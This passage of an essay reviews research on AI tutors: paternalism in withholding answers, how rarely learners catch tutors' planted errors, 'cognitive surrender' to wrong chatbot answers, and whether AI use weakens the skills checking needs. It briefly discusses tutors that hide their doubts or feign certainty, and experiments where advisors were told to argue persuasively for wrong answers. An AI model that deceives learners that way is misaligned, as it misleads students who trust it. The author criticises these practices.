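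**Personalising** what a student sees can be an interference even if every statement is true. Jackson points out that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they receive evidence and on how much a teacher emphasises each reason. But since a tutor has to present evidence in some order, Jackson thinks it might as well choose the order that helps the student most. Personalising may also reduce spillovers, because the tutor can take account of what each student already believes.

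When a tutor withholds different things from different pupils, other people find it harder to notice when something goes wrong. Koralus observes that when everyone sees the same warning label on sugary drinks, they can discuss whether the label is a good idea. If each person gets a different message, they have no shared message to discuss. In a history class, one pupil might get four causes of a war and another only the two that the tutor judged she could manage. Neither would know unless they compared notes, and their teacher might not know either. A school could reduce this problem by letting pupils see the full version and teachers read what each pupil received.

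### Consent and age

An adult who switches on ChatGPT's study mode has agreed to get hints instead of answers and can switch it off at any time, so withholding answers from her isn't paternalism on Jackson's definition. But she hasn't agreed to be told false things or to have the tutor hide its doubts. She might also want a tutor that makes her think at the start of term, but want the answer at midnight before a deadline. A tutor could accommodate both wishes by letting her choose in advance how long it should withhold the answer. Consent means less when a lecturer requires the whole course to use a particular tutor, because a student can refuse only by dropping the course.

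A school cannot rely on consent in the same way with young children. Bullock calls paternalism "soft" when it interferes with someone who cannot yet make competent decisions about their own inquiry, and "hard" when the person can. Her objections concern hard paternalism, so they don't show that a teacher must let a seven-year-old decide how to learn division.

Giesinger (2019), in *Paternalism and the Justification of Education*, compares children with adults who take a language class. The adults chose the class, can leave it, spend only a few hours a week there and learn a limited skill. Children mostly don't choose their school, education fills much of their time, and it shapes their characters and values. He concludes that educating children needs a special justification, which includes showing that they cannot yet direct their own learning. He also notes that some adolescents judge about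 as well as some adults, so age alone is a poor guide. A tutor could instead give teenagers more control over hints and answers as they show they can use it well.

Giesinger doesn't think children's immaturity justifies deceiving or manipulating them. He wants teachers to appeal to whatever reasoning abilities children already have and encourage them to question what they hear. On this view, a pupil's youth can help justify withholding an answer or choosing her reading, but it does much less to justify false simplifications or pretended certainty.

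One way to identify the worst practices is to ask whether they would still work if students knew about them. Hints can still work when a tutor announces that it will give nothing more, but a tutor that announced it would sound certain when it wasn't would no longer convince students by sounding certain. Croce shows why discovery matters with the example of Emma, who removes the names from job applications because her colleague Frank is biased against women. Croce approves of this in general, but not if Emma knows that it will destroy Frank's trust in her. A student who discovers that her tutor has been hiding its doubts may likewise stop believing its explanations even when they are sound.

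### Guiding students with questions

Koralus hopes AI can help people think without steering them towards a conclusion. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions and positions on a topic but doesn't try to win her over. The teaching can succeed even if the student ends up disagreeing with the tutor.

Koralus argues that when a question changes someone's mind, the new view can still be their own, whoever asked it. For example, many people begin by thinking that knowledge is justified true belief. A tutor then asks about someone who looks at a stopped watch that shows noon, when it happens to be noon. The person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people decide that the person doesn't know the time. They then give up the definition because of their own judgement about the case. Koralus thinks people should aim for views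 that would survive any appropriate question, a state he calls "erotetic equilibrium".

Koralus recognises that questions can also be used to manipulate people. A food delivery app might ask a hurried customer whether she has seen today's most popular dishes. She might then order one for fear of missing out, though she would have chosen fish and vegetables if she had thought about it. Koralus therefore wants AI systems to aim at truth themselves, and users to control how the systems guide them. He also wants strict privacy, because people who think others might read their unfinished thoughts may start to censor themselves.

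Koralus proposes a design but does not test it, and the design has a weakness that matters for novices. As he acknowledges, the tutor's own opinions still influence which questions it asks. If a faulty tutor's questions lead a student to a median of 7, she may defend that answer against every further question the tutor asks. She needs to be asked whether the list is in order, but that is the question the tutor is least likely to raise. Koralus wants communities of inquirers to supply the questions that matter in each field. In a school, teachers could do this by giving the tutor questions to raise on every topic. For medians, one could be how many values should lie below the median.

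Neutrality also suits some subjects better than others. A tutor that never reveals its view may help a student deciding whether lying is ever right. But if a student still believes the median is 7 after twenty minutes of questions, she needs the tutor to tell her that it is 4.5 and explain why.

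## How often do learners notice an AI tutor's mistakes?

In studies that exposed learners to an AI's mistakes, the learners caught from about 15% to more than 90% of them. The lowest rate comes from people trying to learn a subject from a faulty chatbot, and the highest from engineering students who only had to judge whether a solution was right. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from adults solving puzzles rather than students taking a course.

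### Errors in the middle of a lesson

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 177 college students and adult learners who used a chatbot to learn introductory statistics. The chatbot's replies contained planted errors, which are false statements deliberately put into a tutor's output. Participants worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, or consult an online textbook or a search engine, at any time. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

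On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' belief in their own ability, so a student misled by a chatbot may blame herself.

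Learners probably noticed more than the 15% of errors they reported, since a learner might find a reply odd, check the textbook and carry on without pressing the button. The share they noticed is unlikely to have been very high, though, because learners who had corrected most of the errors for themselves should have done better on the practice problems. The 15% figure also leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't measure how well learners told bad replies from good ones.

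The comparison of scores also has a weakness. The study was quasi-experimental, so learners were not assigned entirely at random to see the errors, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues used statistical methods designed to estimate the effect of the errors, and other differences would have to be large to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that some learners checked a reply only if it clashed with something they already believed. A novice with no opinion about standard deviations will see no clash, and one with a misconception may see a clash only when the chatbot is right. Other learners assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often. The paper also mentions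 mental overload and a preference for short-term gains as possible reasons for missing errors.

Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more for women and for learners who knew less statistics beforehand. A group can report errors as often as others and still lose more from the ones it misses, so a school that counted only reports could overlook the students whom errors hurt most.

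### When judging is the whole task

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave 38 engineering students four multiple-choice problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. Each came with an answer and a short explanation from GPT-5.1, and two of the four answers were wrong. The students rejected the wrong answers in 70 of 76 judgements (92%), but they also rejected the right answers in 16 of 76 (21%).

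False alarms were so common that the students would often do better to believe every answer. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, using their own judgment is better than accepting everything only when more than about 19% of the answers are wrong. At the 7% error rate that Herklotz and colleagues found in GPT-4's exam feedback, the students would reject about three right answers for every wrong one they caught. The survey itself may have made them suspicious by asking whether an answer was right.

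The students were highly confident in most of their judgements, including some of the wrong ones, so their confidence gave little indication of whether they were right. Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements overall (a correlation of −0.36). But 16 of the students' 22 mistakes were rejections of correct answers, so this doesn't show that frequent users believe more false ones. Students who find the subject hard may also use AI more, so the correlation doesn't show that using AI weakens judgement. All of these figures are rough, because the study had 38 volunteers from one institution and only four problems.

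Deutsch and Oca chose wrong answers that GPT-5.1 gave consistently. They showed the model screenshots of 20 mechanics questions, and it never answered three of them correctly in 100 attempts at each. On two of those three, it picked the same wrong option every time, so asking it again would not have exposed the mistake.

Students can miss errors even when a teacher asks them to look for them. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering class in which 30 students analysed a ChatGPT o1 solution that contained three mistakes. Eleven students found all three, seven found none, and the class as a whole found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. One student first solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and didn't know how to proceed. Similarly, a student who rechecks a tutor's median without sorting the list can repeat the tutor's mistake.

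In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), an early study, physics students judged 47% of the ChatGPT answers they had requested to be correct, while experts judged about 22% correct. The paper reports a "false-positive rate" of 57%, but its other figures suggest that this is the share of believed answers that were wrong, and that students believed about 35% of the wrong answers. They also believed 91% of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. ChatGPT makes far fewer mistakes now, but students could still believe a third of them.

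### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 adults on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents. Anyone can test that answer in a few seconds by adding up the prices, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

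In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

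People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. The chatbot group's confidence didn't fall significantly as they encountered more faulty answers.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about it, as people do with a calculator. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and its answer was faulty, they followed it 73% of the time. They overrode it and got the puzzle right 20% of the time, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7%.

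The 73% probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. Someone can think about the bat and ball, decide on 10 cents, and then see the chatbot give the same answer. The chatbot's faulty answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people didn't open it, the 14-point fall in the first experiment means people lost about 27 right answers for every 100 faulty answers they consulted. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than the 80% follow rate suggests.

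A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% among people working without the chatbot, and from 20.4% to 12.1% among its regular users on puzzles where it gave faulty answers. When the chatbot was accurate, regular users under the time limit still got 71.3% right. A student in a hurry may therefore gain a great deal from a good tutor but be especially vulnerable to its mistakes.

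A learner who can't check an answer can still avoid a false belief by withholding judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with access to AI rarely do this. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people with it declined only 6%. In a later experiment that measured confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

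Many search engines and writing tools now show AI suggestions that users didn't request. When Marcoccia and colleagues automatically displayed AI advice alongside film trivia questions, participants declined to answer only 1% of them, compared with 35% without AI. Unlike students doing coursework, these participants may have had no reason to care about the answers and no good way to work them out. But a student new to a topic often can't work out the answer either, and a fluent reply may keep her from noticing that she can't.

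### Finding out that a tutor is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether undergraduates lose trust in an AI that keeps making mistakes. The students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an advisor, GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

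The students learned from the advisor's record only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Across the experiments, with this feedback, an always-right advisor persuaded them 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without it, the always-right advisor persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. The instructions had warned everyone that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically.

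A good record can also make a later mistake more convincing. In the first experiment, an advisor that had been right four times in a row persuaded 23 of 24 students to abandon a right answer. The students had felt unsure about these questions, and the researchers had told the advisor to be as persuasive as possible, which no reputable tutor would be when arguing for a wrong answer. Still, this group's situation was the closest to that of real students, because most AI tutors are usually right.

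Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues obtained a much more encouraging result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners working on twelve mathematics problems to receive either no feedback or feedback that contained errors every time, half the time or never. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson. Those whose feedback was always accurate and those whose feedback was always faulty both improved significantly, and by more than those who got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was faulty half the time did not improve significantly.

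Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-faulty group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. These learners took more time and reported more confusion than those without feedback, and learners who saw more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. But the experiment didn't vary thinking time separately, so we can't tell whether extra thought caused the gain. Feedback with one wrong step may also contain several useful ones, which could also have contributed. Seeing the same questions twice can't explain the difference, because the group without feedback also saw them twice.

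Steinbach and colleagues' summary contradicts itself about whether learners found the faulty feedback useful. They write that the always-faulty group gave the highest ratings, but also that ratings declined as errors increased. The learning gains don't depend on these ratings, but the study isn't reliable evidence that learners like or dislike faulty feedback.

The different subjects probably explain much of the contrast between these two experiments. A learner can check a step in a mathematics problem by working it out, so feedback that is always wrong gives her repeated chances to notice. In a trial run of Jones and colleagues' questions, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between two options. Learners therefore had little to check the advisor's claims against until the researchers showed them the answer. Even in mathematics, occasional errors may be harder to notice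 than constant ones. This could explain why the half-faulty group showed no significant gain, though that result could also be due to chance.

Payment seems to help less than feedback. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, apparently partly because they consulted the AI less. But they still declined only 2% of the questions and lost about 6 cents per question on average, though declining would have cost them nothing.

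When Shaw and Nave combined payment with immediate feedback in their third experiment, people overrode 42% of the faulty answers they consulted, up from 20%. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so their reliance became more appropriate, not just lower. Yet they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it but with the same payment and feedback. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback accounted for much of the improvement. Students may get prompt feedback on exercises with printed answers, but they rarely get it on a tutor's explanation of why a war began.

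### How much prior knowledge helps

Learners who know more about a subject generally notice more errors in it. In Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, those with higher scores at the start were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, asked 102 physics students to rate answers to three questions of increasing difficulty. All of ChatGPT's answers were flawed. On the hardest question, about fluid dynamics that most of the students had not met before, they rated one of its answers as highly as the correct sample solution.

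Knowing the subject helps students see what to check in a solution. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students judged ChatGPT's or Gemini's solutions to a physics problem. Those who had solved at least part of the problem themselves checked signs, units, assumptions and the logic of the procedure. Twelve students had trouble following the mathematics, which would make such checks difficult. All 20 solutions were correct, so the study doesn't show whether students would notice a mistake.

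A student can also reject a false claim for a bad reason. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes students who had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected an AI's suggestions about their work. Those who identified a fabricated claim about learning theories used what they already knew about the subject. Some students rejected another flawed suggestion, but for reasons that could lead them to reject good ones. A researcher who counted only rejections could not tell these two groups apart.

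Expertise gives only limited protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, sometimes with a wrong suggestion from an AI. When they saw only the AI's verdict, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons without highlighting the relevant text, the two groups did not differ significantly. Both groups did worse with wrong suggestions than with no suggestions, so even experts may stop using some of what they know.

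Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were harder to persuade when they were confident in their first answer, so confidence could protect a misconception as well as a correct answer. Overall, though, an advisor arguing for the truth was more persuasive than one arguing for a falsehood only when students were already very confident. Perhaps these students knew enough about those questions to recognise a good argument.

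Li suggests waiting to give students chatbots until they have learned the basics of a concept and are preparing for a test. This fits the evidence on prior knowledge, but beginners are often the students who most need someone to explain things. The case for waiting is weaker when the tutor is very accurate on the topic or a teacher is nearby.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Deutsch and Oca's students caught about six times the share of errors that Li and colleagues' learners reported. Deutsch and Oca's students had studied the subject or were studying it, and judging was their only task. Li and colleagues' learners were meeting introductory statistics while trying to finish practice problems. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters. A student who uses a tutor for homework seems more like Li and colleagues' learners, so her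 catch rate is probably closer to theirs.

The effort of checking explains less of learners' failure to catch errors than one might expect. Li and colleagues gave learners a textbook, a search engine and a reason to use them, and most errors still went unreported. Shaw and Nave's puzzles took even less effort to check. When they added payment and feedback, the accuracy of people working without the chatbot rose from 42.4% to 64.2%, so many of these people could solve the puzzles but had not been making the effort. Their problem was mainly habit, whereas a beginner in statistics may also lack the skill. Making checks easier would probably do more for learners who already intend to check than for those who see no reason to.

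Some errors are also much easier to spot than others. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students most often mentioned false citations and invented facts. A student can check a citation by searching for it, without understanding the subject. But students can describe only the errors they noticed, so they may mention false citations often partly because these are easy to catch. The paper also suggests that students miss subtler errors in complex or unfamiliar subjects, where they are most likely to want help.

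A tutor's approval of a wrong answer may be the hardest error for a learner to notice. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research by Li and others, who found that students have more difficulty detecting feedback that calls their wrong answer right. A student has less reason to recheck her answer when the tutor accepts it than when the tutor rejects it. When Jacobs and colleagues' voice tutor missed a mistake, a child who already thought her program was correct would have had little reason to question the tutor's silence.

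## Does learning with AI weaken the skills that checking needs?

Learners who know more about a subject generally catch more of a tutor's mistakes. If learning with AI leaves students knowing less, it probably also leaves them less able to check a tutor's claims. But most trials of AI in education measure what people know afterwards, not whether they can tell true claims from false ones.

### Programmers learning a new library

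Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, come closest to measuring a skill that checking needs. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions on request. All of them then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

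The group with AI averaged roughly 50%, and the group without it averaged roughly 67%. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI users didn't finish significantly faster on average, though all 26 completed both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, a skill programmers need to catch an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by running into more errors, a median of three per person compared with one for AI users. People learned how Trio works from some of these errors, such as a warning that the program had set up an operation but never waited for it to run.

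The debugging result is only suggestive, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question and a 14-question quiz can include only a few of each. A debugging question also tends to reveal that something is wrong, so it doesn't test whether people would notice the error unprompted. The main result is more solid, partly because Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to make sure people followed the rules. In their first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

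### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort most of the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Got code from the AI, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
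| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | 4 | Had the AI write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or verify their code | 31 min | 24% |

The people who had the AI do their checking got the lowest scores and took the longest. Like those who delegated everything, the two highest scorers first let the AI write the code, but they then asked questions about it. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so extra time seems to help only if people spend it thinking.

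However, the programmers chose these patterns themselves. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable, and might have scored well however they used the AI. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already struggling. Each group had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change its average a lot. The patterns are a good source of ideas for experiments, but they don't show that a student who switched from delegating to asking questions would learn more.

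The randomised comparison has limits too. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn Trio itself. A programmer who needed it for a job might have gone back later to study the AI's code. Several AI users said afterwards that they wished they had looked more closely at the details.

### Tests after practising with AI

The best-known school experiment is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. They divided nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication from their university. One group had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another had a hint-only tutor designed with input from teachers, and the third had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

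KQED reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students with the hint-only tutor solved 127% more of the practice problems. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) notes that they did no better on the test than students who had practised with a textbook and notes. The hints prevented the harm but produced no lasting benefit. A student or teacher who looked only at practice scores would have badly overestimated how much students learned with either chatbot.

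AI help can also affect how adults perform on material they have already learned. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which some people practised with GPT-5 and then lost access to it without warning. The largest had 585 participants after exclusions and used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. People who had practised with the AI solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% for those who had practised alone. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the other group 89%.

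The first of the three experiments found a larger gap on fractions, 57% compared with 74%, but Grace Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in it. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. Since the AI could supply the answers, weak participants who used it were more likely to stay in the sample than those who didn't. The larger experiment avoided this by testing everyone without AI at the start.

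Participants could skip any problem and weren't penalised for wrong answers, so skipping mostly meant giving up. In the first experiment, people who had practised with AI skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%. In the reading experiment, the figures were 8% and 1%. The difference was smaller in the largest experiment, 10% compared with 7%, and could easily be due to chance. Checking takes persistence because it is nearly always optional, and someone who gives up quickly on a problem she has been asked to solve is unlikely to test an answer she already has.

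Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to multiply fractions. The people without AI had just worked through eleven problems on their own, so they were better warmed up, and some of those who had used it may have lost interest when it was taken away. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that getting quick answers from an AI makes unaided work feel slower and harder. They tested people immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the effect fades by the next day or builds up over months of use.

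In the largest experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. This fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but here too people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had access. Neither of these groups had used AI, so the difference probably comes from the kind of person who declines help. Self-selection could also explain some of the low scores among people who asked for answers. The groups did about equally well at the start, but on only three easy problems.

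AI can also improve later test scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it in supervised sessions, with or without AI. They report in the March 2026 version that access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and that the gain was still there a week later. This was partly because students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Handing over some of the work can therefore help if it frees time for the part a student is trying to learn. The same help would presumably be less useful in a course on essay writing.

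### AI tutors in ordinary courses

Laboratory sessions last an hour or less, while a course gives students months to develop good or bad habits. Oreopoulos and Low ran the two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools (*One Click Away*, 2026). They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo during remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with a mix of teaching and other software.

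The programme raised scores on the district's mathematics test by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy's exercises have produced similar gains without an AI tutor. Pupils practised on the site for about 30 extra minutes a week, which could account for the improvement. The median pupil sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most pupils had so few real conversations with the tutor that the trial provides little evidence on whether such conversations build or weaken their skills.

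A trial at the University of Maryland seems more alarming. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the professors selected. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Participation in online course activities, such as discussions and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower in the same-course comparison.

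These effects are hard to believe because so few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026) notes in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the harm fell only on users, they would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average to lower the overall average by 0.37. A loss that large would drop a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class, in many cases after one conversation. Bartanen argues that a real effect would need another cause, such as a change in how the professors taught.

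Chance differences between professors could also explain part of the result. With only 15 professors in each group, a few strict graders could shift a group's average, even though the study included thousands of students. Final grades also measure unaided skill less closely than a supervised test. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, said, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the university has delayed a wider release.

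The Maryland trial also didn't test hint-only tutoring. Professors could switch the assistant to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but Bartanen notes that only two had it on at the end of term. Jing Liu and colleagues report that about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

Jing Liu also studied Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle-school pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But Barshay points out that the frequent users may simply have been more motivated.

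### Who does the reasoning

Few studies of AI in schools can yet establish cause and effect. Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* found 20 among 800 papers, according to *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* by the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026). L O L G O P quotes the finding that students who practised for exams with general-purpose chatbots did worse on closed-book tests than students who used textbooks.

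Bastani and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that it matters who does the reasoning, because the researchers chose which students got answers and which got hints. Students who could get answers did worse on the test than those who practised without AI, while students who got hints did not. Teachers' input to the hint-only tutor may also have contributed to this difference. Shen and Tamkin's study and Grace Liu and colleagues' study support the same conclusion, but more weakly, because participants decided for themselves whether to ask the AI for code (in the first study) or solutions (in the second).

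An explanation can also leave too little for the student to do. She may follow every step of a worked solution and still not know how to start the next problem. The programmers who asked for code with explanations did well, but some of them may have checked the explanation against the code as they read. Someone who reads the same explanation without checking it probably learns much less.

### Trying first and fixing mistakes

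Asher and colleagues tested what an AI tutor should do after a learner makes a mistake. They recruited 400 adults who could not yet turn a simple fencing problem into an equation. In one practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and a 10-foot gate in one side needs no fence. If the sides have lengths x and y, the right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

After each of three practice problems, one group saw only the correct equation. Another also saw a general explanation, and a third got that explanation plus an AI's account of their own error. The fourth group talked to a hint-only tutor, which asked questions until the participant found the equation or the tutor had replied six times. One participant left out a whole side of the yard because of the gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, then whether the gate took up the entire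 side, and the participant worked out the right equation from there.

The group with the hint-only tutor did best on harder versions of the practice problems. They scored 54%, compared with 48% for those who got a general explanation, 42% for those who got both a general and a personal explanation, and 41% for those who saw only the answer. Asher and colleagues estimate the advantage over the two explanation groups at 0.24 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). They had predicted no benefit, so their expectations probably didn't bias them towards finding one.

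The advantage did not extend to a question about a fence with a missing side or to one that combined several features. The tutoring also took 13.3 minutes on average, about twice as long as the other kinds of feedback. People who spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems might have learned just as much.

People with the tutor eventually got the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. Those who corrected more of their errors scored higher on the practised skills. Asher and colleagues think this is because working through a mistake to a correct answer teaches people how to solve the problem and shows them that they can. But people who learn quickly would also correct more errors, so the correlation doesn't establish that correcting errors raised their scores. Oreopoulos and Low mention a small experiment in one class that randomly varied whether students had to use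 an AI tutor after mistakes. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

Asher and colleagues also argue that students should try a problem before getting any help. Their own experiment can't show this, because all four groups had to try first. Their argument rests partly on studies like Bastani and colleagues', in which students could ask the chatbot for an answer before doing any work. The inference is sensible, but a direct test would give two groups the same tutor and let only one of them ask for help before trying.

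Learners are poor judges of which kind of help works. People who got explanations rated their feedback as more effective than people who saw only the correct answer did, but the explanations did not reliably improve their scores.

### From knowing a subject to checking a claim

The argument that AI weakens checking is that some uses of AI leave people knowing less, and that people who know less catch fewer errors. Randomised experiments support the first claim for chatbots that give answers on request. Most of the evidence for the second compares people who already differed in what they knew, such as the more and less knowledgeable learners in Steinbach and colleagues' experiment, and these people may also have differed in confidence or care. None of the trials of learning with AI described here measured how many of a tutor's errors each group could catch afterwards.

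As a hypothetical example, suppose a student catches 60% of a tutor's errors on topics she understands and 10% on topics she doesn't. If she understands 67% of a course, and the errors are spread evenly across it, she will catch about 43.5% of them. If AI use reduces the share she understands to 50%, she will catch 35%, a drop of 8.5 percentage points, which is half the 17-point drop in her knowledge. If AI also makes her check half as often, she will catch only 17.5%. A test of subject knowledge would detect the drop in her understanding but not the drop in how often she checks.

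A student may encounter more of the tutor's errors in the topics where she is worst at catching them, because she asks for the most help with what she understands least. If using AI has left her with more topics she understands poorly, she will also ask it more questions.

Test scores can also fail to measure the knowledge that makes checking easy. Suppose one student has memorised how to find a median and gets ten out of ten on a test. Another understands what a median is but makes careless slips and gets eight. If a tutor gives them both a wrong median for a list of 41 numbers, the first student has to sort the list to check it, while the second can count how many numbers are above and below it. If learning with AI produced more students like the first, average test scores might rise while checking got harder.

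Practice at correcting errors also isn't quite the same as practice at noticing them. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, the tutor marked each equation right or wrong, so people learned to fix mistakes it had already found. Shen and Tamkin's programmers without AI had to run their code to find out whether it worked, which is a form of checking and may have helped them on the debugging questions. But they usually got an error message when something went wrong, and a student reading a false explanation of a war's causes does not.

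Students check many claims using what they learned in earlier years, so the damage depends on what they fail to learn. A student who let a chatbot do her calculus homework could still test some of its answers with algebra. Grace Liu and colleagues point out that fractions and reading comprehension are foundations for more advanced skills. A pupil who never learns fractions properly will have trouble for years when testing a tutor's claims about probability, gradients and chemical concentrations.

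## Which tutor designs lead learners to check?

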